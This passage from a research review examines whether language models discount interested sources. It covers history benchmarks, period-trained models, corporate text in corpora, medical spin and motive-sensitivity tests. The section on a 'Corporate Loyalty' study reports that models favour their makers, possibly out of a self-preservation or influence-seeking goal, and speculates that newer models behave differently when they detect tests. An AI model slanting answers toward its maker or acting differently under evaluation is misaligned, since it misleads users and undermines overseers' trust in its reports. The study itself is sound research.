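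Some of the failures had nothing to do with propaganda. One prompt asked for a museum label about a serious Soviet industrial accident in 1957 but did not name Kyshtym. The model invented a dam burst that swept away villages and killed hundreds of people.

The share of inadequate answers also varied by country. Among countries with at least 30 events, it was highest for Guinea (38%), followed by North Korea (22%), and was 12% for Russia and the Soviet Union and 11% for Germany. Ortu and colleagues suggest that models do better on the Holocaust and Stalin's purges because historians have documented them thoroughly. If so, the models did well on Germany largely by repeating historians. Models that discounted official accounts on their own should have done better on Guinea, whose government has had fewer published critics, although some of the failures there may reflect a lack of information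 about the events.

The dataset is also a poor test of how models treat the victors' side of Western history. It contains 100 events from China but only two each from Britain and the United States. Its factual accounts come mostly from English-language or Western scholarship, so a model that defaulted to Western sources would score well.

No professional historian helped to compile the accounts, and some contain errors. For example, the entry on Guinea's Cultural Revolution has 1960 in its title and 1968 in its text. The judges' strictness also varied so much that the absolute percentages mean little. One judge found fault with 28% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another with 8%. As a check, five people rated 30 answers, and their majority verdict matched that of the judges on 86% of them. This agreement is encouraging, but the sample is small.

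### Writing revisionism on request

All five models usually complied when the prompts asked for the revisionist account, for instance by requesting a post that defended a country against "false accusations" (last column of the table). The ranking of the models is unreliable because two judges rated GPT-4.1-mini and Grok-3-mini the most resistant and the third rated them the least.

Ortu and colleagues describe this as a systemic failure of robustness. The failure is serious if users publish the results, but it is not evidence that the models believe the revisionist accounts. A historian could write a convincing Soviet communiqué for a museum exhibit without believing it, and would need source criticism to do it well, because the task requires knowing what the Soviet government wanted readers to think. The same models had given mostly factual answers to neutral prompts about the same events,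 so they could still produce the factual account.

Ortu and colleagues scored only the first response, so finding out what a model believed would take a second question. After the model wrote the speech, researchers could ask it in the same conversation what really happened, or set it a task that depended on the answer, as Slocum and colleagues did with their oven code. If the model kept to the revisionist version, the partisan user would have changed its account of the past.

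### Memoirs

No one seems to have published a test of whether language models discount memoirs. This is surprising, because historians have firm rules for handling memoirs, and the title page usually shows who wrote one and what stake they had in the events.

The closest work treats memoirs as a standard of truth. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) examined a model-written autobiography with a scene for each of 366 days. The audit verified only 12 scenes and found that the record contradicted 19, while 114 had no independent source. For the rest, more than 80% of the checking relied on the subject's two published memoirs and a collection of the subject's own anecdotes. The paper calls personal archives "the only ground truth that exists for a life".

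Langlois and Seignobos would have objected that a scene matching the subject's memoir has the support of only one interested witness, and that the model may have learned the story from that witness. Most of the verified scenes were either facts about the subject's public career or stories the subject had told in public for years, and repeating a story does not corroborate it.

*Beyond Recall* (2026) used the autobiographies and memoirs of 14 historical figures to fit models to individuals. The figures included Olaudah Equiano, who wrote about his enslavement, and the Jamaican nurse Mary Seacole. A writer's self-image is useful for this kind of modelling whether or not it is accurate. The approach resembles Bloch's reading of Saint-Simon's memoirs.

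A proper test could use an obscure official's memoir whose claims historians can check against archives. Researchers would sort the claims into flattering, neutral and damaging, train a model on the book, and measure how much each kind changed its answers. They would also need to train a second copy of the model on the same claims from an author with nothing to gain. Colonial administrators' reports and the records of people who took part in atrocities would suit this method because they often contain excuses and admissions in the same file. HistoricalMisinfo covers some colonial history, but it tests what models say about events, not how they treat a particular record.

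### Models that have not read the critics

In any such test on a famous memoir, a modern model may simply repeat criticism from reviews of the book in its training data. Researchers have recently trained several models only on text from before a certain date. Their training data excludes the work of later historians, so any doubt in their output about a memoir published shortly before that date would be less likely to be repetition.

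Telling a modern model to ignore later information works much less well. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905 to 1914. A program trained to date prose placed most of the results in the 21st century, even when the prompt included 20 examples of period writing. After a smaller version was fine-tuned on period passages, the program dated its output to the period, but expert readers still picked out the real passage from three imitations 56% of the time, when guessing would give 25%.

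The table describes three models that developers trained from scratch on period text.

| Model | Training text | Later material that got in |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 54 billion tokens of English, 1700–1913 | The founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 |
| talkie | 260 billion tokens of English, up to 1930 | Some details of the Second World War and the United Nations |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1.28 billion characters of Chinese, intended to end by 1840 | At least four later books and a 1924 editor's notes |

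*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces some of these leaks in TypewriterLM to library catalogues, which often date a journal by its first issue. A series that began in 1882 could therefore bring in a later volume that described Czechoslovakia. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) mentions another cause, the modern introductions and footnotes that often come with old books. This is the worst kind of leak for a test of source criticism, because editors use introductions and footnotes to warn readers about an unreliable author, and a single annotated reprint could supply the criticism that the experiment needs to exclude.

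Pre-modern Chinese texts are harder still to date. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) reports first assigning each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This method matched the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty, so his collected works were included. Liu then used a modern model to sort the books by their titles and opening lines, and deleted paragraphs with signs of later editing. After this, one medical classic still contained 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor.

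### The outlook that period models inherit

Models trained on historical text reproduce the attitudes of the people who wrote it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish text from before 1918. When the researchers prompted two of them with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model produced a stock figure of the antisemitic press, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness. The larger one produced text in the style of a demographic report, with invented statistics. It gave the province's total Jewish population as 82,000, then a few lines later gave the number of foreign Jews there as 700,000.

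These are single samples written in response to a leading phrase, and a neutral opening produced a birth notice. They show that the models can write this way but don't establish that they do so unprompted. The larger model's sample is still worrying for source criticism, because it presents a hostile claim as neutral measurement and no longer identifies the kind of newspaper that made such claims.

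A model's outlook also depends on whose writing survived. Library books, most of them from Harvard's collections, make up about 99% of TypewriterLM's corpus, while proceedings of the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, make up 0.07%. Luo and colleagues therefore describe the result as only "one possible 1913 worldview". Witnesses in criminal trials often had obvious motives to lie, so a corpus with more trial records might teach a model more about self-serving testimony than one made up of treatises.

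Lüshi-1840 may be the closest example of a model trained on victors' history. Court chronicles dominate its material on the Qing, China's last dynasty, so it learned much of what it knows about Qing politics from the government's own record. Liu measured how difficult passages about each year in a later history of the dynasty were for the model to predict, relative to a modern model. This relative difficulty began rising gradually before the intended cutoff, from a low in the 1770s, and was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for those up to 1820. The court chronicles in the corpus end in 1820. Liu also trained two smaller models, one with later court records and one without, and their results diverged from the 1820s, where the added records begin. The limit of the model's knowledge is therefore roughly the end of the court's published account.

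Official histories also shape Lüshi-1840's account of the Ming, the dynasty that the Qing replaced. Qing officials compiled the standard history of the Ming, and the Qing court claimed to have taken the empire from rebels who had already overthrown the Ming. In the late 18th century, the court destroyed many hostile books. A researcher could test whether Lüshi-1840 treats the court's claim as more credible than a modern Chinese model does. Liu used Lüshi-1840 to study knowledge cutoffs and did not address this question.

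### Knowing what an author would say

A reader has to know what an author would want others to believe in order to discount that author's claim. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tests something close to this ability with a benchmark of 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Many of the questions ask a model to answer as a particular kind of writer would.

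One question is how Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922, would likely have judged the importance of the British official Thomas Babington Macaulay to the emergence of Western education in India. Basu's actual answer was that Indians had introduced it themselves, and that the Hindu College existed long before Macaulay wrote his Minute in favour of English. One wrong answer comes from an 1882 report in which a commission of the colonial government gave the Minute the decisive role. Both Basu and the commission had a stake in the answer, since he wanted to credit Indians and the commission served the government that had acted on Macaulay's advice.

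The best models did fairly well at writing passages to fit a specified context. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 71.7, on a scale where real passages from the period average 90. Information about the author helped, as GPT-5.4's score on these tasks fell from 68 to 54 when the researchers gave it the wrong author and context for each question. The models also tended to caricature, using "thee" and "thou" too often and making women too pious.

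talkie scored only 32.9 when it wrote freely. It did better on a different measure, which compares the probability a model gives to a real period answer with the probability it gives to wrong ones. On the same kind of task, talkie's base version preferred the real answer 25% of the time, compared with 14% for a "modern twin" that its developers had built to the same design and trained on web text. Some of this advantage comes from old-fashioned style.

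*Chronologic* rewards a model for reproducing Basu's view, whether or not Basu was right. A model could do so perfectly and still accept every nationalist history as fact. Underwood and colleagues did not set out to test whether a model would also compare the two accounts claim by claim, as a source critic would. Basu's motive is a reason to doubt his general conclusion, but little reason to doubt the founding date of the Hindu College, which other records can confirm.

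### Using period models to test for source criticism

None of these projects appears to have tested whether a period model discounts interested sources. In the most prominent experiment with talkie, reported in *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026), 240 people interacted with either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predicted the model's moral judgments. Those who used talkie became less inclined to think that people in the past were more moral than people today.

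Manstein's memoirs, the obvious choice for a test of source criticism, appeared too late for any of the models in the table, but talkie could be tested on those of an earlier German general. Erich Ludendorff helped to direct Germany's war effort from 1916, and in 1919 he published a book that blamed the defeat largely on the home front. An English translation soon followed, so talkie may well have trained on it. Researchers could measure the probability that talkie assigns to Ludendorff's explanation and compare it with the probability assigned by its modern twin, which was also trained on a century of later criticism. If only the twin assigned a low probability, the reason would probably be the work of later historians. If talkie did so too, it might have discounted Ludendorff's account without relying on them.

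It might also have read his early critics, because reviewers and political opponents attacked the book as soon as it appeared. Using only period text removes only later criticism, so the best material would be a memoir that was published shortly before the cutoff and attracted little notice. The English edition of Langlois and Seignobos's manual of historical method dates from 1898 and could be in talkie's corpus or TypewriterLM's. Such manuals are less of a problem, because a model that learned their rule about memoirs and applied it to a book nobody had reviewed would be practising source criticism.

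Period models have also learned little history, which is a more practical difficulty. In a test by Luo and colleagues, the conversational version of talkie gave the right year and a further correct detail for only 34.5% of historical events before its cutoff. TypewriterLM's best result was 6.2%. Researchers cannot test whether a model would discount Ludendorff's claims if it has barely learned them, and they could easily mistake its failure to repeat them for caution.

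Training for conversation can also introduce modern habits. Levine and colleagues used one Claude model to judge talkie's answers and another to generate practice conversations, and they acknowledge that this gave talkie some modern traits. An earlier version wrote in listicles after this training. If the conversational version of talkie wrote "according to Ludendorff", the phrase might have come from Claude. Luo and colleagues reduced this risk by limiting each practice answer to words from a period document and a short list of common function words. Researchers could avoid it altogether by measuring the base models' probabilities instead of holding a conversation.

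Even then, talkie and its twin differ in more than their access to later historians. Web text differs from digitised old books in subject and style, and it contains fewer scanning errors. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from a period model only in its cutoff. A cleaner comparison would keep the model and the claim the same and change only the author, for example by attributing Ludendorff's explanation of the defeat to a Swiss observer with no stake in the army's reputation.

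## Company statements and sponsored research

Companies have an interest in what people believe about their products, and they publish a great deal about themselves. A press release or an "about us" page is easy to recognise as a company's own account, but a sponsored scientific paper may name its sponsor only in a funding note at the end, or not at all.

### How much of a corpus companies write

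Estimates of the corporate share come from open corpora. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate a large model's labels on a sample of pages. The classifier matched about 92% of the labels the large model was confident about. They also measured what was left after each of two filters that developers use to select better text. FineWeb-Edu scores pages for educational value, and DCLM-fasttext selects pages that resemble a reference set made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

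| Format | Whole corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product pages | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Organisations' news and press releases | 3.4% | 2.6% | 0.6% |
| Organisations' "about" pages | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| News articles | 9.0% | 6.7% | 3.9% |
| User reviews | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

The first three rows add up to 16.6% of the unfiltered corpus, but this is only a rough guide to how much companies wrote. The organisations include universities, government agencies and charities, and the product pages include descriptions of university courses. But a press release that a newspaper printed as its own story would probably count as a news article.

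The FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext filters both remove a lot of promotional text, although neither checks whether the author has a stake in the claims. FineWeb-Edu also removes most of the user reviews. Before filtering, the corpus has about six times as much text from product pages as from user reviews. FineWeb-Edu raises that ratio to about 20, while DCLM-fasttext lowers it to a little over two.

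Other audits used different categories but also found a lot of promotional text. In *Register Always Matters*, Myntti, Henriksson and colleagues (2025) report about 421 billion tokens of advertisements and commercial sites in another English corpus, compared with 404 billion tokens of news. When they trained small models on one kind of text at a time, the model trained on commercial text was among the worst. This result is weak evidence about whether the text was truthful, because the tests covered subjects such as school science and common sense, and the model trained on news also did poorly.

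*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) covers more than 90 snapshots of Common Crawl. Homepages, news articles and blogs together made up over 65% of documents, but the paper doesn't separate companies' homepages from those of individuals. It suggests that homepages improve models' knowledge because they "provide factual information on people, places, and items". A historian would accept a company's homepage as evidence of the company's address, but not of its safety record.

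The share also varies by language. *CLASSLA-web* (2024) found that promotion made up 23% of texts in a Slovenian web corpus but only 5% to 8% in Bosnian, Montenegrin and Macedonian ones. Across seven South Slavic languages, the share rose with national income per head (a correlation of 0.94). *The Growing Gains and Pains of Iterative Web Corpora Crawling* (2026) puts promotion at 12% to 20% in newer versions of the Slovenian, Croatian and Bulgarian corpora. How developers collect pages also affects the share. *Know thy corpus! Robust methods for digital curation of Web corpora* (2020) found considerably more promotion in a general crawl of British sites than in a collection of pages that Reddit users had upvoted.

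Evidence of an author's interest in a claim is often on a different page from the claim itself. *AboutMe* (2024), a dataset built to study how filters treat different kinds of website, pairs each site's "about" page with a random page from the same site. Pretraining normally treats the two as separate documents, so a model may train on advice about back pain with no sign that the site's owner sells mattresses.

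These audits measure how much promotional text a corpus contains, but not how that text affects a model's answers. Waight and colleagues expect institutions that publish a lot and repeat their phrases to have the most influence. Many marketing departments do both, but the training experiment by Waight and colleagues used only Chinese text. A comparable experiment on companies would train one copy of a model on a firm's press releases and another on independent reporting about the same products.

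An assistant can also find company text through web search, even if it was never trained on that text. If it then repeats a firm's praise of itself as fact, it has failed to judge a document whose web address it could probably see, but this failure is not evidence about its training. Li and colleagues' retrieval experiment showed the same kind of effect with state media.

### Models as witnesses about their makers

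A model may itself be an interested source when it discusses the company that built it. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, tested whether models treat their makers' controversies more leniently than those of other companies. They gave 206 negative news stories about seven companies to 21 models built by those companies. Most of the stories came from the *New York Times* and links posted on Hacker News, a technology forum, between April 2024 and April 2026.

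The researchers put the stories into 25 prompt templates. Some asked the model to summarise the story or say whether its author was fair, and others asked whether to boycott the company or leave a job there. All but one template included the full text of the story. A model judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable its language, content and completeness were to the company, and the researchers averaged the three scores.

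A simple average would be misleading, because some models are kinder to everyone and some companies have worse scandals. Finke and Casper therefore fitted this equation:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the story + effect of the judge + effect of the template + partiality × (½ if the story is about the model's maker, −½ if it is not) + error

A company's model can be partial even if it averages 3.0 on both stories about its maker and other stories. If rival models average 2.4 on the first group and 3.0 on the second, the stories about that company are worse, and its own model scores them about 0.6 points too high. The researchers divide this difference by the four points between the lowest and highest possible scores, which gives a partiality of 0.15. A partiality of 1 would mean a model was always as favourable as possible to its maker and as unfavourable as possible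 to everyone else. Zero means no difference, and −1 is the reverse of 1.

| Maker | Partiality | 95% confidence interval | Range across its three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.130 to 0.183 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.048 to 0.133 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.037 to 0.057 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.031 to 0.047 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | −0.003 to 0.015 |
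| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.026 to 0.017 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.025 to 0.000 |

The evidence of partiality is strong for the first four companies, and the researchers found none for the other three. The effects are small on the original scale, at about 0.6 points out of a possible four for xAI and 0.14 for OpenAI. Finke and Casper argue that these numbers look smaller than they should because no usable model could come near 1. That is reasonable, but it does not show how often a user would get a misleading answer.

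The researchers registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance. Adjusting for whether a story broke after a model's knowledge cutoff barely changed the results, and the judge models showed no sign of favouring their own makers. But no people scored the answers, and the estimates for the two Chinese companies rest on few stories. The automatic search found only ten about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba, so the researchers added 15 by hand.

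For each of the four companies whose models showed partiality, the newest model was the least partial or tied for least. Companies may be correcting the problem, or newer models may be better at detecting tests and behaving differently during them. With three models per company, the pattern could also be due to chance.

### Doubting only the critics

Some of the partial answers used the methods of source criticism. One story reported OpenAI's allegation that DeepSeek had improperly harvested its data. Asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more, DeepSeek V4 Pro answered no and described the allegation as an unsubstantiated claim by a direct competitor. A historian would also want to know that the accuser was a competitor. The same historian would be equally suspicious of DeepSeek's denial, and would apply the rule when the accused was another company. (Finke and Casper picked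 this example because its score was unusually favourable, so it isn't typical.)

Claude models doubted unwelcome news more often when it concerned Anthropic. In a keyword search for signs that a model suspected a story was fabricated, 22% of their answers about Anthropic matched, compared with 9% of their answers about other companies. Some matches are false positives, and doubt is more reasonable for the stories that broke after the models' training data ended. Still, the pattern resembles Bagge's complaint that the Weibulls were rigorous mainly with accounts they disliked.

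The two newest Claude models were also the only ones in the study that sometimes disclosed their conflict of interest unprompted. In one answer, Opus 4.7 told the user that Anthropic had made it and that its analysis deserved "appropriate skepticism on that account". In another, it cited the same conflict when it refused to say whether to boycott Anthropic. Disclosure lets the user discount the answer, but it doesn't make the answer less partial. Finke and Casper recommend that developers train models to disclose such conflicts.

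### Corpus, later training or loyalty

Finke and Casper offer three explanations for the partiality. A company may have deliberately trained or instructed its model to protect its reputation. It may have done so by accident, for example by training the model on employees' writing, which may be unusually positive about the company. Or the model may have developed its own goal of protecting its maker, perhaps because this helps it preserve itself or gain influence.

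Company text on the public web probably can't explain the observed pattern by itself. Every developer's crawler can collect xAI's press releases, so they should make every model more favorable to xAI. In the equation, this would appear as an effect of the stories, not as partiality in Grok, xAI's model. Public text could produce the pattern if each company's training data contains more of that company's text than its rivals' data does, or if a model that has learned to answer as Grok gives more weight to what xAI writes about Grok.

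Finke and Casper found hints of deliberate training in Anthropic's guidelines for Claude's behavior, which say Claude should be careful about its own actions that could damage Anthropic's reputation. OpenAI's equivalent says models should consider the company's "broader goals of benefiting humanity" when interpreting its principles, and the researchers think this could lead a model to protect OpenAI without anyone intending it. Both documents also call for unbiased answers. xAI's head of engineering acknowledged in 2025 that someone had changed Grok's instructions to block sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. That instruction is a clear case of deliberate bias, but it concerned web search and can't explain this experiment's results.

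A model could judge its maker leniently because it has learned favourable facts about the company, because it reads this particular story less critically, or because it has learned a polite tone for the subject. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because it tested only finished models, and all three predict the same mild answer. Having the story in the prompt makes the cause harder to find.

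Researchers could narrow down the cause by giving the same stories to copies of one model saved before and after fine-tuning. If the gap already existed before fine-tuning, the corpus would be the likely cause. They could also tell a model that a different company had made it. None of the 25 templates names the model's maker, so the models probably relied on what they had learned about their own identity. If the model then favoured the newly named company, favourable facts from the corpus could not be the whole explanation. That result would still not show whether the loyalty was the developer's doing or the model's. Researchers would need the company's training records to determine that.

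Even a complete explanation would answer only part of the question about source criticism, because the stories in the experiment mostly came from journalists and critics. The experiment therefore tested whether models discount criticism of their makers. A test of self-serving testimony would give models the companies' own statements and check whether they discounted a rival's statements more than their maker's.

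### Spin in medical abstracts

Scientists have an interest in how readers see their results, even when no company is involved, because journals and employers reward positive findings. In medicine, spin means reporting a trial in a way that overstates the treatment's benefits, for instance by drawing attention away from a disappointing main result. One study found spin in about 60% of abstracts for trials whose main result was not statistically significant. Training corpora often include abstracts. The corpus described in *Data, Data Everywhere*, for example, includes 4.2 billion tokens of abstracts from PubMed, the main index of medical papers.

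*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 22 models from 2023 and 2024 were misled by spin. The test used 30 abstracts of cancer trials in which the treatment had not done significantly better on any main outcome. For an earlier study of human readers, medical researchers had rewritten each abstract without spin and replaced the treatments' names with neutral labels. One original abstract concluded that treatment A was "at least as effective" as its comparator, and the rewritten version concluded that it was not more effective.

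When asked directly whether an abstract contained spin, the models were right 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right 97% of the time. In a separate test, each model rated from 0 to 10 how likely the treatment was to benefit patients. The table shows how much higher the ratings were for the spun abstracts than for the rewritten ones.

| Reader and instructions | Difference in rated benefit |
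|---|---|
| Human experts, in the earlier study | 0.71 |
| Models, with no mention of spin | 3.38 |
| Models, told their own earlier verdict on whether the abstract had spin | 2.59 |
| Models, told the correct verdict | 1.94 |
| Models, asked to look for spin and then rate the treatment | 1.14 |

Models that were good at detecting spin also shifted their ratings more than the human experts did. Like the models in Robinson and colleagues' experiment, they had the skill but mostly did not use it unless prompted. The spin also carried over into the plain-language summaries the models wrote for the public. Three model judges rated treatments 2.5 to 4.3 points higher after reading summaries of spun abstracts than summaries of the rewritten ones.

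The comparison with human experts is weakened because the two versions of an abstract differ in more than tone. Some spun abstracts omit results that the rewritten ones include. In one pair, the spun version reports a statistically significant improvement in a subgroup, while the rewritten one gives the non-significant result for all patients. A reader who rates them differently is partly responding to different evidence. The rewritten abstracts also state plainly that the treatment was not more effective, and some of the gap may come from models taking that sentence at face value.

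The researchers repeated the test on 150 abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research, using GPT-4o to remove the spin. The difference in ratings was smaller, at 1.99 points. Telling the models the correct verdict reduced it to 1.05, but telling them their own verdicts did not help. Asking them to look for spin first worked less well than it had with the cancer trials.

Yun and colleagues tested whether a model compares an author's conclusions with the author's numbers. Historians also make this comparison, but it does not require knowing who the author is. The earlier researchers had removed the authors' names from both versions, and the test did not vary what the authors stood to gain. A model could score perfectly on this test and still give a drug company's trial the same weight as a public hospital's.

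### Who paid for the study

Medical researchers have compared the published results of funded and independent studies, whereas historians have to guess how often an interested witness makes false claims. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) summarises some of this medical work. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies with drug-company funding tend to favour the companies. In a 2007 analysis of nutrition research, studies funded entirely by industry were about seven times as likely as those without industry funding to reach a favourable rather than an unfavourable conclusion.

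These comparisons justify some discount, and Bayes' rule shows how it would work. The rates below are again invented.

| Result of the trial | If the drug works | If it does not | Odds multiplied by | Belief, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, favourable | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
| Company-funded, favourable | 90% | 45% | 2 | 67% |
| Independent, unfavourable | 20% | 80% | 0.25 | 20% |
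| Company-funded, unfavourable | 10% | 55% | 0.18 | 15% |

In this example, a company's favourable trial still raises belief in the drug, but by less than an independent one would. An unfavourable company trial lowers belief by more than an independent one would, because it is a statement against the company's interest. A model that ignored company-funded research would fail to adjust its belief in either case.

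It is harder to establish how much to discount company-funded trials than to show that they report favourable results more often. If half of all drugs worked, the invented rates would make 67.5% of funded trials favourable, compared with 50% of independent ones. The funded figure would be the same if companies' trials were as reliable as independent ones but 79% of the drugs they tested worked. A reader who already knew that companies choose promising drugs would then have no reason to discount the trials themselves.

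*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes how funding can bias a literature without anyone committing fraud. A company can publish its favourable studies and keep the others private. It can fund honest scientists whose methods or opinions already suit it, and the funding helps their careers and spreads their views. It can also pay for sound research on other causes of a harm its products contribute to, as Coca-Cola did with studies linking obesity to lack of exercise.

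The choice of statistical standard can also affect whether a result counts as significant. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that Meta's researchers used a lenient threshold (p below 0.1) in a study of benefits to users' well-being. Studies of the 2020 US election that Meta carried out with outside academics used stricter corrections for testing many outcomes at once. One of them estimated a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who left the platform. The p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.076 afterwards, so the study reported the result as not significant, although it would have counted as an effect under the lenient threshold.

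A reader can't detect most of these practices by checking a paper's conclusions against its numbers, since both may be accurate. The funder's identity is often the only warning. Unfavourable studies that a company withheld are also missing from a model trained on the published literature, just as censored texts would be.

A company's internal documents are often better evidence than its public statements because, like Halder's wartime diary, they were not meant to persuade the public. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that in the late 1970s the oil company Exxon made remarkably accurate predictions of global warming and did not disclose them. A model that applied source criticism would give an internal finding of harm more weight than the same company's public reassurance, even if the reassurance appeared in far more documents.

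### Measuring a discount for funding

Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, provide a way to measure such a discount. Their benchmark gives a model a biological hypothesis, such as that a drug reduces a gene's activity in a certain type of cancer cell. It then reveals up to 16 related experimental results one at a time, and the model states the probability that the hypothesis is true after each. The effect of a single result is

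weight of evidence = 10 × log10(odds after ÷ odds before)

The weight is the multiplier from Bayes' rule on a logarithmic scale. A multiplier of 4 has a weight of about 6, and a multiplier of 2 has a weight of about 3.

The benchmark describes each experiment and its outcome but doesn't name a funder. Researchers could add one, keep everything else the same and compare how much weight the model gives each result. With the invented rates above, a favourable result should lose about 3 units of weight when a company paid for it, and an unfavourable one should count for slightly more than if it came from an independent laboratory. Researchers should test unfavourable results too, because a model that had only learned to distrust the word "funded" would discount both.

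Such a test would need to allow for how badly models weigh evidence in general. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could rank likely hypotheses above unlikely ones, but their stated probabilities were no more accurate overall than answering 50% every time. The models also tended to change their minds more than the results justified. Igoe and colleagues trained an open model to state better probabilities, and it did considerably better than either. (They work for Edison Scientific, the company that built this model, so they are an interested source too. They have released the data and code, which lets others check the result.)

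For a model to discount funded research when the prompt doesn't name the funder, the name would need to have appeared in its training data, preferably near the finding. Abstracts often omit the funder, and some fields don't require authors to disclose it anywhere. Bosten and Kleinberg found that 27.65% of 58,687 papers on language technology had at least one author with an industry affiliation, and that the share was more than a third in 2024. The field's main association did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest at its conferences. Affiliations usually appear on a paper's first page, so a model trained on the full text could learn who employed the authors, but often not who paid for the work.

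## Tests that give the model a speaker with a motive

A prompt can state exactly what a speaker stands to gain, so the model doesn't have to recall or infer it. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, tested how models from 2024 and early 2025 use this information. In short invented scenarios, the larger models adjusted their trust much as a rational listener would, but with real advertisements this match almost disappeared.

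### A rational listener

The standard of rationality comes from Oktar, Sumers and Griffiths (2024), in *A Rational Model of Vigilance in Motivated Communication*. They assume that a speaker wants the listener to act in some way, and that the speaker cares to some degree about both parties:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ is the speaker's benevolence. It is 0 for someone who cares only about their own gain and 1 for someone who cares only about the listener's. The speaker imagines a naive listener who believes everything, and tends to say whatever would lead that listener to the action with the highest joint reward:

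chance of saying u ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward if a naive listener hears u)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β sets how consistently the speaker chooses the most rewarding words. The real listener knows that speakers choose their words this way and uses Bayes' rule to infer the facts from those words. The model can therefore use the speaker's benevolence and payment to calculate how likely that speaker would be to make the claim if it were false.

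Suppose one of two credit cards, A and B, is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. The listener has no idea which, and someone recommends card A. Let λ be 0.8 for a friend and 0.2 for a stranger, let a commission on card A be worth 1 to whoever earns it, and set β to 3. For simplicity, assume the naive listener always takes the recommended card.

If B is the better card, the paid stranger's joint reward is 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for recommending A and 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 for recommending B. The stranger still recommends A with probability exp(2.4) ÷ (exp(2.4) + exp(0.6)), or 86%. The same calculation gives the rest of the table.

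| Who recommends card A | Chance if A is better | Chance if B is better | Odds multiplied by | Belief in A, from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend, no commission | 92% | 8% | 11 | 92% |
| Friend, commission on A | 95% | 14% | 6.7 | 87% |
| Stranger, no commission | 65% | 35% | 1.8 | 65% |
| Stranger, commission on A | 95% | 86% | 1.1 | 53% |

The same recommendation is strong evidence when it comes from the unpaid friend but almost no evidence when it comes from the paid stranger, who would probably have made it whether or not the card was the right one. The commission weakens the friend's recommendation by only five points, because a friend with a high λ would rarely recommend the wrong card for money.

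The model also gives extra weight to statements against interest. When the stranger could earn a commission on A but recommends B, the model's belief in B rises to 75%, compared with 65% when no commission is at stake.

The model also does not treat every incentive as a reason for doubt. If the stranger earned the commission only when the listener ended up with the better card, the recommendation would raise belief in A to 95%. A merchant who writes to his business partner about prices has a similar incentive, since both lose money if the figures are wrong. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) found that people reason this way too. They trusted advice less when a selfish speaker profited at their expense, but when the speaker shared their payoff, a larger incentive made them trust it more.

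In the same study, 626 people rated recommendations from speakers who varied in closeness and payment. The model's predictions correlated with the average ratings at 0.94 to 0.99, although the researchers had fitted three of its parameters to those ratings, which makes a close fit easier to get. People departed from the model in the earlier experiment by Oktar and colleagues, where some of the stranger's recommendations left participants thinking that the card was worse than other cards. In the example above, a paid recommendation may have no effect, but it can never make the card seem worse. The participants may have suspected that a company willing to pay $1,000 for a new customer has a poor card to sell.

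In the model, the unpaid stranger's recommendation raises belief only to 65%, because someone who cares little about the listener has little reason to pick the right card, and the formula has no term for a general preference for telling the truth. Source criticism differs here, since historians usually assume some such preference and would count having nothing to gain in a witness's favour.

### Advice and secretly observed answers

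The first experiment by Wu and colleagues compared what people say to influence others with what they reveal by accident. They adapted a game that Watson and Morgan had used with human players in *Can epistemic vigilance explain the underuse of social information?*. Two players look at pictures of blue and yellow circles and estimate how many more blue ones there are. Player 2's pictures have the same answers as Player 1's but are harder. After a first guess, Player 2 either receives a number from Player 1 as advice or secretly sees Player 1's actual answer, and can then change the guess.

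GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each played both parts. As Player 2, both models moved their guesses less towards advice than towards secretly observed answers. They also moved further when the players shared the reward than when they competed for it, and this affected them more than it had affected people. Human players had moved about 34% of the way towards advice and 37% of the way towards observed answers. Reasoning in writing before answering made the models more trusting overall, and they usually moved more than 60% of the way when they did so.

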